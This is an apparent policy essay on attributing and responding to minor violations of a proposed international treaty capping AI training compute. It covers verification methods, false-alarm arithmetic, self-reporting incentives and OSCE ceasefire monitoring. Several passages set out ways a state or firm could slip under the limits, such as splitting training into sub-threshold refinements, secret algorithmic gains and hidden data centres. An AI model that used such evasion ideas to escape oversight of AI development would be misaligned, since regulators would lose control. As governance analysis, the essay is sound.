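# Attributing and responding to minor violations of an international AI development agreement

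## What the agreement would limit and what counts as a minor violation

An international AI development agreement is a treaty in which states would limit how powerful the AI systems built on their territory may become. No binding agreement of this kind is in force. The proposals mostly limit computation, because officials can count it and nobody can yet tell from the plans for an AI model how dangerous it will be. A training run (the computation that produces or further develops a model) is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

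Small breaches of any such limit, such as a company's miscount or a ministry's late filing, will occur long before a flagrant one. A minor violation is a breach, intentional or not, that is too small to defeat the agreement's purpose by itself. Other governments will often have only an ambiguous finding, meaning evidence that fits both a violation and an innocent explanation. If they overreact, they may wreck a useful agreement over a clerical error, but excusing every breach may invite incremental cheating, in which a state gains a large advantage through many violations, each too small to provoke a response.

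### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither includes verification or enforcement, and Lonergan does not count them as arms control.

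Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

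Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They still seem some way apart, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which also reported that they would next meet in Miami in mid-December. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these outcomes limits the size of a training run.

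### The reference agreement

Defining a violation exactly requires a treaty text, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides one, article by article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. They want to prevent anyone from building it until it can be done safely, though they concede that the political will is missing. The draft is a useful example even for readers who don't share their fear, because its limits are numerical and many of its institutions come from nuclear and chemical treaties.

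The limits on training look like this:

| Computation in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval, no monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

Before a run in the monitored band starts, the state must file a report that includes all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. A state that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it. The run may resume only with permission.

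Scher and colleagues require states to keep every chip cluster above a certain size in a declared facility, because these rules would be hard to check if nobody knew where the chips were. The cut-off is the capacity of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip that performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so smaller stocks can stay outside the system. States must submit a register of their clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, then update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

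Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus and approves each challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The Coalition Technical Body receives the reports and registers, keeps the list of approved techniques and proposes changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General can change a threshold alone in an emergency, for thirty days. Because the Council acts by consensus, the accused can block the inspection in a dispute between the two founding members. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each country independently monitor the other with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence (its "national technical means"). The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both countries.

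Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting data on what a party does, and verification means judging from that data whether the party is complying. Ifft, a retired State Department official writing around 2005, places that judgment at the political level in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Ifft adds that inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but leave the word "violation" to their governments.

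Minor violations would be common under this draft. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. A developer could therefore break the rule without producing anything alarming. The draft also covers steps that lead up to a dangerous system, such as moving chips or doing certain research, and its many registers and notices leave a lot of room for small breaches. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, leaves little room for them because, as Ifft explains, it bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them.

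### A training run near the limit

Suppose a declared site has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The site is about sixty times the size at which registration begins. It trains one model for 23.1 days, or close to two million seconds. If every chip ran at full speed throughout, the run would use 2×10²⁴ FLOP.

No site manages that. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and engineers call the share of the theoretical maximum that actually goes into training the utilisation. The total is then the number of chips, times their speed, times the seconds, times the utilisation:

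- at 40%: 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2×10⁶ × 0.4 = 8×10²³ FLOP
- at 60%: 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2×10⁶ × 0.6 = 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP

The operator declared 40% utilisation, and inspectors approved the run on that basis. The run is legal at 40%, but at 60% it exceeds the limit by a fifth and falls under the ban. It would reach the limit at almost exactly 50%, which Scher and colleagues assume in one of their calculations and describe as optimistic. Reaching 60% would therefore take very good engineering, and on that ground alone the innocent explanation is somewhat more likely.

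Another state has readings of the site's power consumption, but they are consistent with both 40% and 60% utilisation. Chips draw power when they move data as well as when they compute, so power consumption is only a rough measure of how much arithmetic they have done. The inspectors' access to code and data should eventually settle the question, but in this example no one has used it yet. If the state alleges a violation and utilisation was 40%, it has raised a false alarm. If it stays silent and utilisation was 60%, a model exists that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

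### Five kinds of minor violation

Ifft ranks violations by seriousness. The least serious are technical or unintentional, the next are violations with little substance that the press or a parliament turns into a political issue, and the most serious have "real military significance". This ranking is useful once the facts are known. A government with an ambiguous finding also needs to consider causes, because the same power curve could result from an honest mistake or a deliberate violation.

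The most common minor violation is late or incorrect paperwork. Ifft describes widespread failure to file the declarations required by the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and warns that zero tolerance for technical breaches would catch many countries, including the United States. The draft AI agreement would also lead to many paperwork violations. For instance, Article V counts a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so a data centre would violate the agreement if it threw out forty broken chips and removed them from its inventory without this certification.

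An operator can also exceed the limit by accident. The one in the example may have declared 40% in good faith, then found a software improvement that sped up the run and not recalculated the figure. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because they avoid disputes over what words mean, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That treaty's history is less encouraging than they suggest, because the cap still left disputes over measurement. The seismic data from Soviet tests were clear enough, Ifft writes, but converting them into explosive yields was difficult, and the resulting charges of violation "may not always have been warranted". Inferring utilisation from power readings poses much the same problem.

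The draft also treats accidents in two conflicting ways. Under Article II, development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under Article IV, a state that finds such a run reports it, halts it and may get permission to continue. Which article applies to the 60% run depends on whether an approval for 8×10²³ FLOP still covers the run once it has grown by half. A negotiator would want to settle that before signature, since Article II would treat a miscalculation as an attempt to create the superintelligence that the agreement exists to prevent.

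Disputed interpretation produces a violation in the eyes of one party only. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had equally authentic English and Russian texts, and Ifft recalls years of argument because "debris" and its Russian counterpart *osadki* did not mean quite the same thing. Scher and colleagues foresaw one such quarrel over FLOP. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an operator could try to count the shorter operations at a discount. The draft blocks this by taking whichever total is higher. (The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the same site at 40% would reach 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP.)

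The boundary between one training run and the next is less clear. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5×10²³ FLOP, stops, and a week later trains it further with 9×10²² FLOP. One government counts both as a single run of 1.04×10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit. The other counts them as a legal run followed by a legal refinement, and the definitions in Article II arguably support that reading. The parties to the Cold War nuclear treaties discussed such compliance questions in a standing consultative commission, usually in private.

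Deliberate probing can look the same from outside. A state might file its register late, or let a training run exceed the limit, to learn what the others detect and tolerate. The refinement trick would suit this purpose because ten further rounds of 9×10²² FLOP nearly double the original training compute, while each round stays under its own cap. Inspectors would have to approve every round, so the developer would need inattentive inspectors or a good legal argument. An innocent explanation can remain believable for a long time. Ifft gives two Soviet cases, neither minor. Officials blamed infected meat for the 1979 anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and they described the large radar near Krasnoyarsk as a station for tracking objects in space. Some people in the West accepted both stories until Moscow admitted breaking the biological weapons and missile defence treaties.

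Finally, the violator may be a private firm acting without its government's knowledge. Most data centres are commercial, and Ifft lists mistakes by industry among the ordinary sources of technical violations. The draft prohibits each state from conducting illegal training runs or allowing them within its jurisdiction, so a company that exceeds the limit can put its government in breach. Attribution (deciding who carried out an act and whether a state is responsible for it) gets harder when the work crosses borders. Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. For restricted research, they make each of the three states responsible for stopping its part.

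### When a violation is a material breach

Treaty law also distinguishes serious violations from lesser ones. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows other parties to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which means either outright repudiation or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or ..." of the treaty. Ifft treats material breach as the formal counterpart of a minor violation, and in most cases it probably is.

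The wording does not quite guarantee it, though, because it concerns how important the provision is and doesn't mention how far a party went beyond it. The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is about as essential to this agreement as any clause could be, so a lawyer could argue that the 60% run is a material breach even if the resulting model is harmless. A register filed three weeks late would be much harder to fit under the definition. This matters because ordinary withdrawal takes twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and a state that has grown tired of the agreement might use a material breach by its rival to leave sooner.

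States that want to keep the agreement have milder options. They can take countermeasures, which are proportionate and reversible breaches of their own duties that the law allows to bring a violator back into compliance. They can also use a graduated response, a series of measures that starts mild and grows harsher if the violation persists or recurs.

### When a violation is militarily significant

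Arms controllers have usually cared more about a violation's consequences than its legal label. The United States traditionally asked for what Ifft calls "effective verification", usually understood to mean detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to respond before the violator benefits from it. Ifft considers a violation significant if it could alter a strategic or regional balance or set off a dangerous chain reaction. This standard allows for some small violations going unnoticed. It works where an advantage takes a long time to build, as with missiles, because a few hidden missiles change little and a few hundred are hard to hide.

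By this measure, the 60% run looks unimportant. MIRI reports an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, each at least eight times the size of the suspect run. Scher and colleagues also rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a 20% excess equals about two months of algorithmic progress.

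But the same trend makes any fixed measure of significance unreliable. After two years, a run at the limit would match one nine times as large at the time of signature, so the agreement would have loosened without anyone breaking it. The draft restricts research to slow this trend and lets the technical body lower the thresholds. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, according to the same estimate. A state with a secret improvement of that size could run the example site at the declared 40% and get the equivalent of nearly 6×10²⁴ FLOP. Even a perfect measurement of the site's computation would miss this breach, because it would lie in the method. Nobody can infer a model's danger from the size of its run with much confidence, either. Scher and colleagues limit FLOP because nobody can reliably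 predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

Copying undermines the other half of the standard, responding in time. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it to any number of other sites, including legal ones, and nobody can easily prove that every copy is gone. An illegal missile can't be copied this way, and inspectors can watch its destruction. Scher and colleagues accept that states could not stop people from using models that have already been published. They also warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control its use, which is harder.

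The time for a useful response is therefore short, and most of it falls before the run ends. At 60% utilisation, the example site passes 10²⁴ FLOP after 19.3 days and finishes the run 3.8 days later. The draft gives a state five days to answer another party's inquiry, so a government that inquired on the day the run crossed the limit could still be waiting for a reply after the finished model had been moved off the site.

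## How a suspected violation is noticed and reported

A government that wants to stop an illegal training run has to suspect it before the run ends. Most suspicions would begin with a declaration, because it gives other governments something to compare with what they observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its scheme on this comparison. Inspectors would check that declarations are accurate and that the declared work is legal, and would also look for undeclared work at both known and hidden sites.

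Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to notice a suspected violation, which they call layers. Three use equipment (security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). The table also includes declarations, inspectors and self-reporting. Its last column is written for an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes a Coalition Technical Body.

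| Source | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Gaps and contradictions in the paperwork | Ready | Technical body |
| Security features in chips | Code and data that a chip processed | On sale, but probably not secure against a state | Technical body |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Pilots | Technical body |
| Power and current sensors | Signs of training, rough level of activity | Laboratory tests and simulations | Technical body |
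| Inspectors | Number and location of chips; code and data if they have access | Ready | Technical body or the inspectors' own government |
| Whistleblowers | False declarations, hidden projects, intent | Ready, effect uncertain | Office running the programme |
| Interviews | Conflicting accounts | Ready, effect uncertain | Interviewers |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases, messages | In use | The agency's own government |
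| Self-reporting | The breach and its cause | Ready, untested | Technical body |

### Equipment at the data centre

AI chips could log the code and data they process and sign the log cryptographically, so their owner cannot alter it. These logs give the clearest view of a run and could show directly whether the example site had used 40% or 60% of its capacity. But Baker and colleagues expect a capable government to get around existing chips' security. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

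Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can attach them to existing chips and both sides can examine the design. A network tap copies a sample of the data that chips exchange, and analysts check whether the sample fits the declared work. The most thorough taps would require new hardware next to the chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 account by the hardware firm Amodo of its own work, describes a pilot with taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (people who try to defeat the system) controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

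Electrical sensors give a less direct view, but researchers have measured some of their error rates. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson gave the detection software examples only of permitted work (a small language model in use and an idle chip), and it raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

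That is a good result for one chip, but if each of the 1,000 chips at the example site produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 2,700 a day. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single alarm and the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson saw no false alarms while watching the model in permitted use, but that lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour.

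An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, which could be ordinary scientific computing. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation. Inspectors can also cause alarms themselves by leaving something out of the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip later sat idle. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without any outward sign, so a monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that they know about.

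A meter on a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a method that relies on the chips in a large training run working in step. The chips compute, then exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power consumption rises and falls with them. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of unconcealed training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. At that rate, an honest site would produce about 67 false alarms during the 23 days of the example run. Combining many readings into one judgment reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A real site might produce more, because testing a model in bulk and the chips' own power management can both create a similar rhythm.

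Neither sensor would settle the example, because that site is allowed to train models and the dispute is about how much computation it did, which power readings measure only roughly. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted computers rerun random segments of the declared work to confirm that it produced the model. Inspectors would count the operations in that work and then check whether the site had chip time left over. For this check they must assume a utilisation rate, and a wrong assumption could implicate an honest operator. If they assumed 50%, which Baker and colleagues say training commonly reaches, an honest site running at 40% would seem to be hiding 2×10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the legal limit.

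Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still described the methods as varying in maturity, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The recent measurements are encouraging, but Kimpson's come from a single chip and the whole-building measurements come from a simulation. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people to notice violations.

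### Inspectors, employees and spies

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected most technical methods to need years of research, whereas people can already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent for long-term inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They could check whether a truck carried a banned missile, but chips look the same whatever they compute, so AI inspectors would need to understand the code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues foresee trouble hiring such people because international weapons inspectors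 earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 or more.

Who employs the inspectors also determines who hears of a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms-control treaties and found that the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases. Such inspectors report to their own government, which can keep the problem quiet or exaggerate it. Multilateral treaties used an institution's staff about half the time, and governments find it harder to dismiss the findings of these inspectors as political.

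Employees may know things that no inspector can observe. The engineer who sped up the example run, for instance, would know that utilisation had risen. Large AI projects have also involved many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These models are old, though, and automation may leave fewer people who could report a violation.

In the programme that Baker and colleagues outline, the company regularly sends its relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors control. All visits last the same length of time, so the employer cannot tell who reported something. Staff can check the employer's declarations about their own work there, since they may not otherwise realise that something they know contradicts a declaration. Inspectors can use the same visits for interviews, looking for inconsistencies that staff reveal unintentionally.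 Staff reports and interviews are both cheap and have precedents, but a state that uses a small, loyal and closely watched team might defeat them. Rewards for reporting can also attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the claim.

Intelligence agencies can notice a violation without the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies are probably better at finding a data centre than at learning what happens inside it. Harack and colleagues think that states can observe the broad shape of each other's computing and power infrastructure, but cannot reliably learn the details of the computations.

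Even a whole site may escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses an estimate that outsiders could detect a hidden site of about 10,000 H100s. It cautions that the estimate comes from one analysis, that smaller sites might also be detectable, and that active concealment needs more study. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A site one-tenth that size would pass it in only about a month, so evidence that agencies can find the larger site isn't very reassuring.

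Forbidden research is even harder to notice because it may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking such restrictions, including searching for covert projects and monitoring declared organisations. It ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits, so it is more a research agenda than a tested system.

### Why most alarms could be false

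Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that states monitor 500 training runs a year and that 1% of them, or five runs, break the rule. A test detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the legal runs:

- violations flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- legal runs flagged: 495 × 0.05 = 24.75
- share of flagged runs that are violations: 4.5 / 29.25 = 15%

About 29 runs a year would raise an alarm, and about 25 of them would be legal. This is because there are 99 legal runs for every illegal one, so a small error rate among the legal runs produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the illegal ones. If 10% of runs broke the rule, 67% of the alarms would be real. A government should therefore take an alarm about a common breach, such as a wrong inventory, more seriously than an alarm about a rare one.

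A second test helps a lot if it is as accurate as the first and independent of it. When inspectors apply it to the 29 flagged runs, it confirms 90% of the 4.5 violations, or 4.05, and wrongly confirms 5% of the 24.75 legal runs, or 1.24. The share of flagged runs that are real violations rises to 77% among those confirmed. However, the two tests together miss about one violation a year, compared with one every two years for the first test alone.

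A legal run that causes a false alarm on the first test may well be more likely than other legal runs to cause one on the second, in which case the tests are not independent. Bulk testing of a model could set off both a current probe and a power meter, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that one persistent condition at a real site could cause false alarms for weeks. The next table shows what happens if some of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second test too. It assumes that the tests still miss real violations independently.

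| False alarms with a shared cause | Runs flagged by both tests | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 77% |
| One-tenth | 7.6 | 53% |
| Half | 17.0 | 24% |
| All | 28.8 | 14% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms removes much of the benefit of a second test. If the two tests share one-tenth of their false alarms, a confirmed alarm is only slightly more likely than not to be a real violation. If they share all of them, the second test is slightly worse than useless, because it discards some real violations and no false alarms. Inspectors would therefore learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the training code or an engineer's account, than from another electrical sensor. This is the main advantage of having six layers. But their independence is also partly an assumption, because most of them compare a site with the same declaration, and one typing error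 in it could set off several at once.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, which also gave them an opportunity for espionage. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, rather than a technical calculation.

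The negotiators never closed the gap between three and seven, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

An AI agreement would need a similar quota of inspections. With the 29 alarms in the example, three inspections a year would cover about a tenth of them and seven about a quarter. If two independent tests had reduced the list to five or six, seven inspections would cover all of it and three would cover a bit more than half. Better tests can make a small quota acceptable, and improving them may be easier than persuading a rival to accept a larger quota.

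States might not request the inspections they are entitled to. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection of a violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger one automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This would remove the political obstacle, but responding to every alarm in the example would send inspectors to 25 innocent sites a year. An automatic inspection would probably need to wait until a different kind of test confirmed the alarm.

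### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better sensors can make a treaty harder to sign, because the data that demonstrate compliance also reveal secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could infer from this how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Analysts could also store harmless-looking reports and extract more from them years later with better AI.

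Daley describes the result as a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Improved analysis speeds up the loop because it makes each piece of data more revealing. As an example of genuine doubt being used politically, Daley cites the possibility of muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as grounds for rejecting the ban.

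The conflict is less severe for some technologies than for others. Daley cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and obviously military, so a satellite can check it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a working factory to find out which. A data centre has some of the disadvantages of both. Outsiders can see the building and its power supply, but the illegal run and the commercial secrets are on the same chips.

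Daley's argument is persuasive about the draft agreement, which requires operators to hand over all their training code and data before a monitored run. But it doesn't show that every improvement in monitoring requires such disclosure. Baker and colleagues suggest running the compliance tests on computers that both sides have secured and releasing as little as a yes or no. Harack and colleagues also think states can verify computations on a large scale while protecting everyone's secrets. If that works, a better monitor could reveal less than a human inspector does now, though Daley considers this approach unproven against a hostile state.

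Daley's remedies aim to slow the loop. Under the first, which Daley calls filterability, the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what others collected, kept and disclosed. These rules cannot bind intelligence agencies, which will combine the official reports with whatever else they have. Daley also wants independent experts to test claims that someone could evade the treaty, using assumptions both sides accept beforehand. The experts would publish their conclusions and margins of error but not the methods, so that politicians could no longer present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible.

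Finally, Daley recommends joint technical trials before governments commit to positions. Scientists from many countries ran such trials for two decades before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and the treaty's verification system used many of their ideas. AI changes too quickly for that schedule, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. This seems the most practical of the three recommendations, since laboratories can measure false-alarm rates and information leaks without a treaty.

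### Reporting one's own breach

Self-reporting avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to infer the breach from power-meter readings, and the government can explain the cause. But a government has little reason to report itself if it expects the same punishment it would receive if caught.

Suppose others would discover and prove a breach with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *P*, while a state that reports itself faces a penalty *R*. Reporting lowers the expected penalty if *R* < *p* × *P*. If *P* is 10 and *p* is 0.9, *R* must be below 9. If *p* is only 0.3, *R* must be below 3. If *R* equals *P*, a state does worse by reporting itself unless discovery and proof are certain. The probability *p* would usually be well below a test's detection rate, because the breach must also be proved, and an alarm that is real 15% of the time is weak evidence.

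If the illegal model is worth *V* to the state, and the state loses it whenever the breach is reported or detected, then reporting is better for the state only if *R* < *pP* − (1 − *p*)*V*. With *P* at 10, *p* at 0.3 and *V* at 2, the penalty for an honest report has to be below 1.6. With *V* at 5 the limit is negative, so even a full pardon would not be enough. Amnesty might therefore persuade states to report clerical errors and useless models, but probably not valuable models unless detection improves.

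Letting states that report their own violations keep the resulting models would be too generous, since a state could then exceed the limit, confess and do it again. For a first accident, taking away what the state gained without also punishing it is a reasonable compromise. Article IV of the draft agreement partly does this, but the presumption of bad intent in Article II would discourage states from reporting accidents. Negotiators could exempt promptly reported accidents from that presumption.

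Companies face the choice of whether to report a suspected violation earlier than their governments do. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report breaches, since they can usually detect a breach on their own premises or territory before foreigners can. A prompt report would suggest that the government was not involved, while silence would suggest that it was, so an innocent government would have a strong reason to report early. But a government that discovers the breach late could be left with no good option, because a late report might look like an admission of complicity.

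Rewards for whistleblowers raise *p* and so make self-reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines that their tips lead to, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. But if companies that confess pay smaller fines, copying this formula would give employees a reason to go to the inspectors before their company can confess, because a larger fine would earn them a larger reward. An agreement could avoid this by paying the same reward to someone whose internal warning leads the company to report itself.

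If violators reported themselves, a larger share of the remaining alarms would also be false. If four of the five violators in the earlier example came forward before the test, the test would still wrongly flag about 25 legal runs, and only 3.5% of its alarms would be real. But the one violator who stayed silent would be more likely than the other four to have broken the rule on purpose.

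## What ceasefire monitors do with small violations

Once inspectors or a foreign government suspect a violation, somebody has to decide what to record, whom to tell and whether to say who was responsible. Nobody has done this under an AI agreement yet, but ceasefire monitors do it every day. They are usually outsiders, admitted by agreement of both sides to watch whether the shooting stops. Verjee (2025), in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, reports that about a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 provided for monitoring, though some of these never led to a mission.

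Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) points out that monitoring missions vary so much that general advice is hard to give. For an AI agreement, the most important difference is whether the monitors only count violations or also name the side that committed them. The best-documented mission that only counted violations was in eastern Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran it from March 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The OSCE is a body of 57 states, including Russia and Ukraine, that decides by consensus.

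### From a gunshot to a daily report

The OSCE recorded an incident when a patrol, camera or drone detected it. About 63% of the violations recorded in 2018 happened at night, when cameras and monitors at forward bases made most of the observations, according to the OSCE's *2018 Trends and observations*. Patrols made most of the daytime observations. The monitors logged what they saw or heard and kept a separate count of explosions, including those from weapons they could not identify.

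They also checked what other people told them. If residents reported an injury, for example, the monitors looked for corroboration before adding it to the mission's casualty figures. In 2018 they recorded about 5,000 violations outside the security zone around the front line, and judged that most were live-fire exercises. They counted these anyway and included the explanation.

Teams sent in their information by 19:30, and the mission published a report the next day in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The OSCE's *Daily Report 299/2019* (2019) is typical. It maps the violations, breaks them down in an annexed table and mentions two cameras that were out of service. That last detail matters because a broken camera and a quiet night otherwise produce the same entry. (The same problem arose with the chip monitor in the previous section, which could miss training without any outward sign.)

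The last step was to refer incidents to the two sides. Ukraine had a joint commission for this, the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, in which Russian and Ukrainian officers both served from 2015 to 2017. The monitors themselves only reported the facts. The OSCE's daily report of 21 December 2021 lists 583 violations in the two eastern regions, up from 44 the day before (OSCE 2021). Its summary describes where the firing had increased and how much of it was explosions, but not who had started it.

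### Counting violations in Ukraine

The mission's mandate explains part of this restraint. *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Neukirch, 2015) lists the mission's tasks, which were to report on the security situation, establish facts about specific incidents, support human rights, help local people and authorities talk to each other, and report any restriction on its own movement. Deciding who was to blame was not among them. An advance team was at work in Kyiv the morning after states agreed on the mission, and a hundred monitors were in place within a month. The OSCE had chosen them from their CVs alone and at first gave them two days' training.

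In late May 2014, before there was a ceasefire to monitor, armed groups abducted two teams of four OSCE monitors and held them for about a month. The mission later began monitoring the ceasefires agreed at Minsk, and it grew. By August 2020 it had 728 monitors from 44 countries, including 53 Americans and 41 Russians, according to the OSCE's *Status Report* (2020).

The table shows what the monitors recorded. The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, and those for 2018 and 2019 come from the mission's annual summaries. The 2019 summary is the OSCE's *2019 Trends and observations*. For 2020, the figure for violations comes from the Kyiv Post, and the figure for restrictions comes from Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021).

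| Year | Ceasefire violations | Weapons inside the withdrawal lines | Restrictions on monitors' movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 320,130 | 3,099 | – |
| 2017 | 401,336 | 4,065 | – |
| 2018 | 312,554 | about 3,820 | about 1,180 |
| 2019 | 299,633 | about 3,660 | about 1,010 |
| 2020 | 134,767 | – | almost 850 |

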